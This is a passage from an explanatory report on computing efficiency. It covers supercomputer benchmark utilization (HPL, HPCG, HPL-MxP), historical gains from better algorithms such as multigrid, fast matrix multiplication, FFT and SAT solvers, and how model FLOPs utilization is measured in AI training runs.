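| Summit | 2018 | 74% | 1.5% |

Fugaku became the fastest machine on the HPL benchmark in 2020, followed by Frontier in 2022, El Capitan in 2024 and LineShine in 2026. The share of peak speed that the top machine reaches on HPL has shown no lasting rise since 2002, though the top machine's HPL speed has grown about 60,000-fold. Decades of work on dense solvers have mostly gone into getting back to 65% to 90% of peak on each new kind of machine.

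### HPCG: a sparse solve

HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves equations on a three-dimensional grid in which each point depends only on its neighbors, so each row of the matrix has at most 27 nonzero entries. Most of the work is sparse matrix-vector products and similar steps, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

On the HPCG benchmark, the K computer and Fugaku both reached about 60% of the speed their memory bandwidth allowed. Each K processor had a peak speed of 128 billion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 64 billion bytes per second. At 0.17 operations per byte, memory could support about 8.3% of peak, and the machine reached 5.3%. Fugaku's processors have more than 25 times the peak speed but only 16 times the bandwidth, so their limit is about 5.0%, and the machine reached 2.98%. The byte count leaves out the vectors, which also use bandwidth, so the real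 room for improvement is smaller than the remaining 40% suggests. The share of peak fell from K to Fugaku because peak speed grew faster than memory bandwidth, while the software did about as well on both.

Some machines have room to run faster. The highest-ranked newcomer on the November list is a South Korean machine that uses the same Nvidia chips and HPE platform as Alps. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) gives its speeds as 342.6 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) on HPL and 4.29 on HPCG. Its HPCG speed is 1.25% of its HPL speed, compared with 0.84% for Alps. Better software could explain the difference, but so could the way each site ran the test.

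The share of peak speed that software reaches may soon rise again without better software. Dongarra and colleagues list the 64-bit peak speed and memory bandwidth of three generations of Nvidia GPUs. At 0.17 operations per byte, these figures give the following limits.

| GPU | 64-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | Sparse limit, share of peak |
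|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 | 4.8 | 1.2% |
| B200 | 40 | 8 | 3.3% |
| Vera Rubin | 33 | 22 | 11% |

Much of that rise in utilization comes from a lower peak speed. Nvidia now designs its chips mainly for AI, which uses numbers with fewer bits, and has cut back on 64-bit arithmetic. A sparse solver would run about 4.6 times faster on Vera Rubin than on the H200, in line with the increase in memory bandwidth, but its utilization would rise ninefold.

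### HPL-MxP: faster arithmetic with fewer bits

A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves a dense system to the same accuracy as HPL but does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops (quintillion operations per second) on it, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is 9.2 times its HPL speed and nearly six times its listed peak, so the score can't be a measure of utilization.

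The trick is to compute a rough answer quickly and then correct it. Suppose a computer is solving 3x = 1 using 0.33 as an approximate inverse of 3. Its first answer is 0.33. Multiplying that by 3 gives 0.99, which is 0.01 short of 1, so the computer adds 0.33 × 0.01 and gets 0.3333. Another round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the approximate inverse stays at 0.33.

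HPL-MxP does the same with a whole matrix. The computer factors the matrix in low precision, then uses those rough factors to correct the answer in 64-bit arithmetic. For a million equations, factoring takes about 670 quadrillion operations, and one round of corrections about 4 trillion. The benchmark's HPL-AI *Rules* allow at most 50 rounds, which would add only about 0.03% to the operation count, so nearly all the work runs on the fast 16-bit units.

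The HPL-MxP score divides HPL's standard operation count by the running time. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) point out in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that this is not a traditional count of 64-bit operations per second. HPL-MxP uses a different method to move the work to different arithmetic units. In the time identity from the first section, this raises the peak speed, but it does not keep the 64-bit units any busier.

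HPL-MxP reaches a smaller share of the peak speed of the units it uses than HPL does. SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese machine with Nvidia B200 GPUs, has the largest speedup on the list, running HPL-MxP 24.4 times as fast as HPL. But a B200's 16-bit peak is 56 times its 64-bit peak, so CHIE-4 reaches less than half as large a share of its 16-bit peak as of its 64-bit peak. Its share of the 16-bit peak would be at most 43% even if HPL had reached the full 64-bit peak.

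The method also works only on suitable problems. Elimination normally swaps rows, or pivots, to avoid dividing by very small numbers, but HPL-MxP uses matrices that don't need it. When Dongarra and Luszczek skipped pivoting on ordinary random matrices, errors grew by a factor of 100 to 100,000. *HPL-MxP*, a critical set of notes on the benchmark, reports that cutting the numbers from 16 to 8 bits roughly doubles the score for the same problem and accuracy. After some teams submitted 8-bit results in late 2025, the organizers set a minimum of 16 bits.

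Sparse solvers gain much less from shorter numbers. Each entry takes 12 bytes, 8 for the value and 4 for its column number, and only the value gets shorter. Cutting the value to 4 bytes gives a speedup of at most 1.5 times, and cutting it to 2 bytes would give at most 2 times. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025) notes that memory bandwidth limits most scientific simulations and that the benefit of mixed precision for them is largely unclear.

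### Three ceilings to compare with AI

These records give three rough ceilings for well-tuned software.

| Type of work | Realistic ceiling, share of peak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix product on one chip | about 90% | The K computer reached 93% on a whole dense solve, which consists almost entirely of such products |
| Dense solve on a whole machine | 65% to 80% | Most of the ten fastest machines in 2026, with Aurora lower at 51% |
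| Sparse solve | about 1% to 3% | HPCG on Fugaku and recent GPU machines; the exact limit depends on the chip's memory bandwidth |

A program made of large dense matrix products that runs at 40% of peak on one chip could speed up by at most about 2.25 times from better use of that chip. If the program were spread over thousands of chips, the limit would be 1.6 to 2 times.

The dense ceilings apply to AI only when the matrices are large enough. At 16 bits, a B200 can do 2,250 trillion operations per second but read only 8 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it needs about 280 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, compared with 5 in 64-bit arithmetic. With 2-byte numbers, a blocked product does b/3 operations per byte, so the blocks have to be at least about 840 numbers on a side. If a program multiplies much smaller matrices and fetches them from main memory each time, memory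 bandwidth limits the chip's speed, even though the matrices are dense.

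## Did linear algebra and other fields gain as much from better algorithms?

Dense solvers still do roughly the 2n³/3 operations that LINPACK did in 1979, so their progress has come from faster chips and from code that uses them more fully. Sparse solvers for physics problems have also gained from better algorithms. They run at 1% to 3% of peak speed, but they do millions of times less arithmetic than the methods of the 1940s.

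### The Poisson equation: from n⁷ operations to n³

The standard example is the Poisson equation, which describes, among other things, how heat settles in a solid block. To solve it on a computer, engineers divide a cube into n cells per side. Each cell's value must equal the average of its six neighbors' values plus a known source term, which gives n³ equations in n³ unknowns.

Elimination removes one unknown at a time. If it works through the cube row by row and layer by layer, each removal links the unknowns within about one layer, or n² cells, and so updates about n² × n² numbers. The n³ removals therefore take about n⁷ operations. This version, called banded elimination, also stores about n⁵ numbers. For 64 cells per side, the answer takes 2 megabytes and the stored numbers take nearly 9 gigabytes.

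The conjugate gradient method, from 1952, starts with a guess and improves it with repeated sparse matrix-vector products. Each product passes information only from a cell to its neighbors, so information needs roughly n steps to cross the cube. Each step takes about n³ operations, for a total of about n⁴.

Multigrid needs only a fixed number of steps, no matter how fine the grid is. Suppose a program sweeps through the cube and moves each cell two-thirds of the way toward the value its neighbors imply. An error that alternates in sign from cell to cell shrinks to a third of its size in one sweep, but a smooth error that stretches across 64 cells takes nearly 3,000 sweeps to shrink tenfold. Multigrid copies the smooth error to a grid with half as many cells per side, where it varies twice as fast and shrinks in fewer sweeps. It repeats this on coarser grids, then adds the resulting corrections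 to the values on the original grid. Each grid has an eighth as many cells as the one before, so all the coarser grids together add only a seventh to the work.

| Method | Operations | 64 cells per side | 1,000 cells per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion | 10²¹ |
| Conjugate gradients | n⁴ | 17 million | 1 trillion |
| Multigrid | n³ | 260,000 | 1 billion |

Rüde, Willcox and colleagues (2016), in *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering*, trace this progress from a 1947 paper by John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine to a 1974 paper on multigrid by Achi Brandt. On the 64-cell grid, the operation count fell by a factor of 64⁴, about 17 million, or 24 doublings. They report that transistors per unit of chip area also doubled about 24 times over the same period.

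The match is looser than it sounds. Rüde and colleagues give 18 months as the doubling time for chips, so 24 doublings take 36 years, but the two papers are only 27 years apart. The comparison therefore understates the algorithms' lead in that respect, but it also overstates it by counting only powers of n. If multigrid needs 100 operations per cell, and utilization falls from 80% for elimination to 1% for sparse work, the speedup on a grid with 64 cells per side is about 2,100, not 17 million. These two factors reduce the speedup by the same ratio on a grid of any size, while the saving in operations grows as n⁴. With 1,000 cells per side, the speedup would still be about 125 million.

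The plain Poisson equation also suits multigrid unusually well. Rüde and colleagues warn that the basic method can lose its advantage in other cases, such as when the material varies from place to place. They also describe a related method, which Disney researchers helped develop, for simulating clothes in animated films. It was 6 to 8 times faster than existing techniques on a model with 371,000 points. A speedup of that size is closer to what users can expect from a better algorithm when the old one was already good.

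More recent gains in scientific software fall between these two cases. The US Exascale Computing Project prepared programs for the first machines able to do a quintillion operations per second. Better algorithms and code made some of these programs at least 60 times faster, on top of the gain from hardware. Planners had expected hardware alone to make programs about 50 times faster on Frontier than on the older Titan. The 60-fold gains were the best cases, and the teams used the extra speed to run larger problems.

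### Fast matrix multiplication

Theorists have also cut the operation count for dense matrix multiplication, but hardly any of that gain has reached practical software. In 1969 Volker Strassen split each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block products instead of the usual eight. The method can be applied recursively to the blocks, so the number of operations for n × n matrices grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

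The exponent of matrix multiplication is the power of n that the best possible method needs. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Strassen's later "laser method" brought the known upper limit to 2.48 in 1986, according to Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024). After that, progress became very slow. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the limit from 2.37287 to 2.37286. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) used an AI system to lower it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. For Chen's 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, that last step would save about 0.1% of the operations, even if the method had no overhead.

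The AI company OpenAI then settled the question within two months. Its AI-generated proofs lowered the upper limit on the exponent to below 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the ingredients of the October proof could not lower it further, but left open whether another method could. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Maier points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

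The proof also gives a minimum for matrices of any particular size. Maier reports that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications, however many additions are used. For Chen's matrices that is about 67 million, compared with 69 billion for the schoolbook method, so a better algorithm could reduce the number of multiplications by at most a factor of about 1,000. The minimum is only four times the number of entries in the answer, so the proof leaves room for large improvements in theory.

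Nobody knows how to use that room. OpenAI's October proof shows that fast methods exist but doesn't construct one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs an algorithm whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as one likes. Like Strassen's, it computes a large block product with fewer multiplications. But Pass calls it "galactic", because the constant factors in its operation count are enormous. If such a method did a million times more work than the schoolbook method at small sizes, it would catch up when n^0.75 reached a million, at n = 100 million. Storing one matrix of that size takes 80 million gigabytes.

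Strassen's method is practical, but it saves little. One round on Chen's matrices removes an eighth of the arithmetic, which is about 0.05 seconds of the 0.39 that Chen's best program took. It also adds 18 additions of 2,048 × 2,048 blocks. Adding two numbers moves 24 bytes, so these additions move about 1.8 billion bytes. If memory supplies 60 billion bytes per second, that takes 0.03 seconds, which cancels more than half the saving. A program can reduce this time by keeping some of the data in cache, but Strassen's method also tends to accumulate larger rounding errors than the schoolbook method. Despite decades of research, dense matrix products on real machines therefore still use close to the same amount of arithmetic as in 1969.

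### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Computing it directly for N samples takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about N × log₂ N. For a million samples, that cuts a trillion operations to about 20 million, a factor of 50,000. Unlike the fast matrix methods, the FFT is simple enough to run fast in practice, and it is used in devices from MRI scanners to mobile phones.

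Most people thought N log N operations was the best possible for a Fourier transform of N samples, but nobody had proved it without restricting the kinds of algorithm allowed. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that needs slightly fewer, on the order of N × (log N)^(1 − ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the result amazing but of no practical value for now. For a million samples, it would save less than a hundred-thousandth of one operation.

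A similar result for multiplying large whole numbers beat another N log N bound that experts widely believed to be optimal. Harvey (2026), who co-developed the previous best method, argues in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that the improvement is enormous by the standards of the subject, although the saving is tiny at any size a computer can handle. Each earlier advance since 1971 had been far smaller.

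On 24 November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform can be computed in about N × √(log N) operations, and that no method can do much better. The proof covers linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) estimates that, for a million samples, the new method would cut the FFT's log N factor from about 20 to about 4.5. A perfect program would therefore do four to five times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. This count leaves out the time spent moving data, which makes up most of the running time of real FFT programs.

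So nobody's code runs faster today, but there is less reason to be confident that a known algorithm is the best possible. For the FFT, researchers held that belief for decades and were wrong, though the improvement they had missed turned out to be small.

### Six fields, and a race between old and new solvers

Linear programming gained slightly more from software than from machines in Bixby's record, and integer programming gained far more. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records from logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning, and concluded that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

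The evidence behind that range is uneven. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and hardware was probably responsible for about half of that. The largest number factored into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time needed to set a record also grew about ten-thousandfold, so it is unclear how much better methods contributed. For some physics simulations, a report arguing for more funding credits algorithms with a speedup of seven orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, and hardware with three.

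Grace warns that people tend to write about problems that improved quickly, and the records on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) show how much this matters. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. The SAT competitions of 2007 to 2011 reused many problems from one round to the next, and the best time on a repeated industrial or handmade problem fell by about 19% a year. At that rate, solvers would become about four times faster in seven years. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, chose problems to illustrate progress, and on one of them the time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, a factor of 180,000. Part of the difference is because SAT solvers improved especially quickly in the late 1990s, and newer computers may account for some too. But nobody can infer a typical rate from problems chosen to illustrate progress.

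Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a more direct test. They put three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III chip, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. They also ran each set on the machine from its own era. The table shows how many problems were solved.

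| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average of three | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average of three | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. Each side solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers could solve. The gap is much larger in integer programming, where Bixby estimates that new software on an old computer would come out ahead by a factor of about 300.

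New hardware alone raised the average number of problems solved by 27, and new software alone raised it by 41. Together they raised it by 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The share of the gain credited to hardware or algorithms therefore depends on which one changes first, as it did for PDHG and GPUs. Some of the newer software relies on newer chips. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one.

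The choice of problems also affects this result. The team left out the very large problems from recent competitions because they needed ones small enough for the old computer. The chosen problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often used them to tune solvers, which probably favored the newer solvers.

### Half of all problems barely improved

A fairer sample would include fields whose progress gets little attention. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms for one task. The sorting family has 25, including merge sort and bubble sort, according to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study.

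They found that around half of the families had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% had improved at least as much as hardware, and 14% had improved so much that people could use the algorithms in completely new ways. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, a page from the same project, concludes that families differ so widely that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field. LP, MIP and the Poisson equation have all improved much more than the typical family.

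Unlike the solver records, the study measures progress by how the worst-case number of steps grows with problem size, and it includes only exact algorithms. This measure would miss almost all of the solver gains. Steepest-edge pricing, presolve and better sparse linear algebra made solving real LPs thousands of times faster, but simplex codes can still need an exponential number of pivots on specially built problems. The measure can also overstate progress. Judged by exponents alone, the new result for matrix multiplication is a speedup of about 30,000 times for matrices with a million rows, but it has not made any program faster.

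The sample is therefore better evidence of how often theorists find a fundamentally better method than of how much faster software became. A family with no theoretical progress may still have gained a lot from tuning, but nobody has measured those gains across all 113 families.

The gains from better algorithms also depend on problem size. In MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve*, Thompson says that algorithms become much more important than hardware once problems reach billions or trillions of data points. For the Poisson equation, multigrid's advantage grows as the grid gets finer, while a faster chip helps every grid equally.

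### Limits that rested on assumptions

Some families of algorithms stopped improving because they had little room left to improve. A program that has to read n numbers needs at least n steps, and many algorithms already come close to a limit like that. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found around half of the problems in its dataset already had algorithms with the best possible growth rate.

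Other supposed limits depended on an assumption, in many cases the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT, a version of SAT with three variables in each condition, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many problems are too hard to solve quickly (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The refutation also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis, which researchers had used to argue that finding the fewest edits that turn one text of n letters into another takes about n² steps. That limit may still be correct, but this argument no longer supports it.

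The refutation gives no practical shortcut for hard problems in general and does not make SAT solvers faster. But it means a family on the "already optimal" list may have room for improvement if its limit depended on the hypothesis.

### Accepting inexact answers

Accepting an approximate answer is another way around a limit. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of stops. Solving it exactly for one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. A much faster method, whose number of steps grows as the cube of the number of stops, finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

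Li and colleagues looked for approximate algorithms for 118 problems, nearly the same set that Sherry and Thompson used. Only about 20% of the problems had gained from approximation. For a given problem size and tolerance, 85% to 90% showed no noticeable speedup over the best exact algorithm, while a few showed speedups equivalent to more than 1,000% a year since the first algorithm for the problem. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that need more than polynomial time to solve exactly have polynomial-time approximations. The share of problems with a linear-time algorithm rose from 35% to 43%.

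The success rate is low partly because 60 of the 118 problems had no approximation algorithms. Some of these problems ask a yes-or-no question, which can't have a nearly right answer. For others, researchers had too little interest to develop any. Even where approximation works, it can lose too much accuracy to be acceptable. About 15% of the approximation algorithms could be off by more than a factor of 10, or by more than 10 units, on large problems.

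## How much of a chip's peak speed does AI training use?

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices, which tuned libraries do at 65% to 90% of a chip's peak speed. Most figures published since 2020 for training runs are between 20% and 55%. Better software could close some of the gap, and some of it comes from how developers calculate these figures.

### The MFU formula

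Google introduced the standard measure, model FLOPs utilization (MFU), in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication.

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes 6 operations per parameter for every token. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also counts attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text:

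operations per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × context length

Width is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, and context length is how many tokens it handles together.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains everything needed for an example. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, or 12.6 million tokens per second, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, which makes about 140 billion operations. (Attention adds only about 2%, so Reflection leaves it out.) Each chip has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. So

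MFU = (12.6 million × 140 billion) ÷ (6,144 × 2,250 trillion) ≈ 12.8%

Reflection reports an MFU of 21% because it measures while the run is going smoothly. The 12.8% figure covers all 21.9 days, including outages. Only 77% of that time went into training steps that the team kept, and dividing 12.8% by 0.77 gives 16.6% for those steps. This is close to Reflection's 18% for the average step, which includes the slow period after each restart. A published MFU could be measured in any of these three ways, and here the highest result is 1.6 times the lowest.

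### Published figures

Google's paper on PaLM reported that training used 46% of the chips' peak speed, well above the figures for GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing, two earlier models. *CART* (2026), a paper on an unusual model design, still places percentages in the high forties in the upper range for language models.

Newer figures come from very different settings. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports benchmark runs on one of Nvidia's clusters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) covers 608 real training jobs that a research group at Nvidia ran in 2025. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written training software with standard training software on a few chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter model, and *Neurograf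 v1* (2026) describes a family of small Romanian models.

| Model or job | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Nvidia V100 | 21% |
| Megatron-Turing | 2021 | Nvidia A100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | Google TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,000 Nvidia H100 | 38% to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 2024 | Nvidia H800 | about 37% (outside estimate) |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark only | 2025 | 576 to 2,304 H100 | 54% |
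| 608 Nvidia jobs, average | 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 2026 | 8 H100 | 49% to 51% |
| MiniCPM5 16B (mixture of experts) | 2026 | 8 H100 | 24% to 28% |
| Neurograf, mid-size models | 2026 | 4 H100 | 48% to 52% |
| Llama 3 type, 8B | 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | 43.5% |
| Beam (mixture of experts) | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |

The figures rose between 2020 and 2022 and have shown no clear trend since. Every figure above 50% comes from a benchmark or a handful of chips. Other kinds of model can use a far smaller share of peak speed. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) gives 1.43% for a recommendation model, a type that does little dense arithmetic.

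### Why MFU figures are hard to compare

MFU depends on the number format because chips do more operations per second with shorter numbers. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion with 8-bit numbers. In Patel and Nishball's test of GPT-3 on 128 H100s, the 16-bit version reached 54% MFU and the 8-bit version 39.5%. That works out to 534 trillion and 781 trillion operations per second per chip, so the 8-bit version was nearly 1.5 times faster despite its lower MFU.

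Some developers measure utilization against a chip's 16-bit peak whatever format they train in. By this measure, Hu's fastest fully reported 4-bit recipe reaches 86%, compared with 43.5% for the same model in 16-bit. The chip's 4-bit peak is four times as high, so the 4-bit run uses only about 22% of it. It was still about twice as fast as the 16-bit run, but its final training loss (the model's prediction error) was 2.1% higher.

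MFU can also rise without any gain in speed. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 chips that mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. During debugging, the team sometimes switched to 16-bit only. The speed stayed about the same, but MFU rose because it is calculated by dividing by the chips' peak speed, which is lower for 16-bit arithmetic. The 4- and 8-bit arithmetic had not helped this run much, so something other than arithmetic, probably memory or communication, was limiting it.

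The computation in mixture-of-experts models is easy to miscount. Part of each layer is split into many separate blocks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. Counting all of Beam's 501.3 billion parameters, instead of only those each token uses, would inflate its MFU 21-fold. One Nvidia job on 288 chips had a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best on the company's clusters. The corrected figure was 18%, because the software had assumed that the experts worked on wider data than they did.

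Nvidia's engineers found the error with counters built into the chips, which record the share of time the matrix units are busy. Multiplying that share by the ratio of the chip's actual clock speed to its maximum gives a utilization figure without any formula for the model. Across the 608 jobs, utilization averaged 25.0% by the counters and 25.1% by MFU, although the two figures often differed by several percentage points for individual jobs.

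Even with correct counting, mixture-of-experts models use chips less fully than dense models do. With the same standard software on eight H100s, He and colleagues measured 23.5% MFU for a mixture-of-experts model and 48.7% for a dense one. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so its matrices are smaller, and the tokens must be sent to the chips that hold their experts. Developers accept the lower utilization because these models need much less arithmetic. A dense model with all of Beam's 501 billion parameters would need 21 times as many operations per token as Beam does. Even at 54% MFU, it would take about eight times as long to train.

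Activation recomputation also lowers MFU. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them can take more memory than the chip has, so a program can discard them and recompute them later. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, so the chip does four units of work instead of three, and MFU counts only three. On one Nvidia job that generated images and video, MFU was 26% while the counters showed the chips 34% busy. Counting the repeated work raised the 26% to 33%.

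Attention is another source of disagreement. The formula counts comparisons between every pair of tokens, but a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which is about half as much work. Attention accounts for about 12.9 billion of the 57.9 billion operations per token in Hu's count. Halving the attention count would lower the 16-bit MFU from 43.5% to 38.7% with no change in speed.

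The share of its advertised peak that a chip can reach varies by model. *LLMQ* (2025) measured the speed of one very large matrix product on several Nvidia chips. An L40S reached three quarters of its advertised peak, while a 4090 reached 103% and a 5060 Ti 108%. An H100 lowers its clock speed under heavy load to limit power and heat. During a long matrix product, Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz, against the 1,830 MHz that Nvidia uses to calculate the peak. At that speed, the chip can't exceed 74% of its advertised peak even if its matrix units never stop.

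### Losses inside one chip

He and colleagues profiled one training step of a model with half a billion parameters on H100s. The speeds in this table are rough averages of their measurements for each kind of routine.

| Part of the step | Share of compute time | Speed while running, share of peak | Contribution to MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix products | 55.9% | about 75% | 42 points |
| Attention | 16.6% | about 40% | 7 points |
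| Normalization, activation functions, optimizer | 24.4% | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Other | 3.1% | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The total is about 49%. The whole program reached 41.7%, so roughly a seventh of the time went to communication and other gaps between computations.

Over a quarter of the compute time goes to steps with very little arithmetic, such as rescaling numbers and updating the parameters. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which matrix products made up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer. The other steps are memory-bound because they do only an operation or two on each number they fetch. They also run on the chip's general-purpose cores, which on an H100 do a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the matrix units. If these steps took no time, the 49% would rise to about 67%.

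The share of peak speed used also depends on model size. On four H100s, the mid-size Neurograf models reached about 50% of peak, but the smallest, with 160 million parameters, and the largest, with 6 billion, were well below that.

### Communication and waiting

A large model has to be spread over many chips, which spend time exchanging results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts this overhead at 10% to 15% with 64 chips. Placing a 512-chip job on randomly chosen machines can make it two to three times slower because the network gets congested.

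Splitting matrices over more chips also makes each piece smaller, which lowers the number of operations per byte. GPT-3's matrices are 12,288 numbers wide, so each piece is 3,072 wide when split across four chips and 1,536 wide across eight. Patel and Nishball report that splitting across four chips works better, even though an H100 server links eight chips with fast connections.

Other work on the same chip can also slow communication. Beam's developers found that one normalization routine took up so many of the chip's cores that the communication routines had to wait. Replacing the normalization routine cut the time for each training step by 10%.

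Training on longer texts also uses less of a chip's peak speed. Llama 3's MFU fell from 41% to 38% when Meta lengthened the context from 8,192 tokens to 131,072, because each text had to be spread over 16 servers. Beam's MFU was 21% in its main training, 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000.

Cluster size seems to have little effect on the share of peak speed used, at least in benchmarks. Llama 3 405B stayed near 54% whether Nvidia used 576 chips or 2,304. Among the 608 real jobs, there was no simple pattern either. The average was 29% on eight chips, 35% on 1,024, and 14% on 5,888. The kind of model and the care people took with it probably mattered more than the number of chips.

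Chips also sit idle when work is divided unevenly, because at each step every chip needs results from the others and must wait for the slowest. Suppose two chips each take half of one long text. Each token attends to the tokens before it, so later tokens take more work. If we cut the text into four equal pieces, their attention work is in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. The chip with the first half has 4 units of work and the chip with the second half has 12, so the step takes 12 units of time. Beam's software gives one chip the first and last pieces and the other chip the middle two, so each has 8 units of work and the step takes two thirds as long.

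Small pauses add up in the same way. Python, the language that controls most training programs, occasionally pauses to free unused memory. If thousands of chips pause at different moments, each pause delays all the other chips. Beam's developers made every chip pause at the same time, once every 50 steps.

### Failures, restarts and idle chips

Beam's training stopped and recovered 103 times, or about once every five hours. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. The chips then ran slowly, taking a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal MFU. Reflection estimates that a typical restart sets training back by about an hour in total. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it was back to full speed.

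About five of the 21.9 days produced no lasting progress. The cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of those days, and the 103 restarts, at 9.7 minutes each, took only 0.7 days. Most of the rest probably went to a few long outages and to repeating work done since the last saved copy of the model. For the last fifth of the training steps, the team changed how often it saved copies and improved its detection of faulty hardware, and the share of productive time rose from 73% to 92%.

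MFU doesn't count spare chips. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main run. The other eight did less important work and stood ready to replace any that failed. Google also loses computing capacity, less visibly, when its job scheduler leaves it stranded. A scheduling rule found by an AI system recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

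The best evidence on everyday use comes from Nvidia. Over two weeks, training on a group of its internal clusters averaged about 20% MFU, well below the 35% to 50% that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy. That average covered only the fifth of workloads that reported MFU. Some of the loss was due to carelessness. A team training a robot model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on, which made the chips run slow extra checks every time they communicated. Turning it off made utilization 2.5 times as high.

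### Byrnes's ceiling argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2026 that this kind of improvement has a ceiling. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience training language models, but the core of the argument is simple arithmetic. Utilization can't exceed 100%, and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Better use of the chip might make a fixed job ten times faster over two years, but the speedup can't then grow to 100 times after four years and 1,000 times after six.

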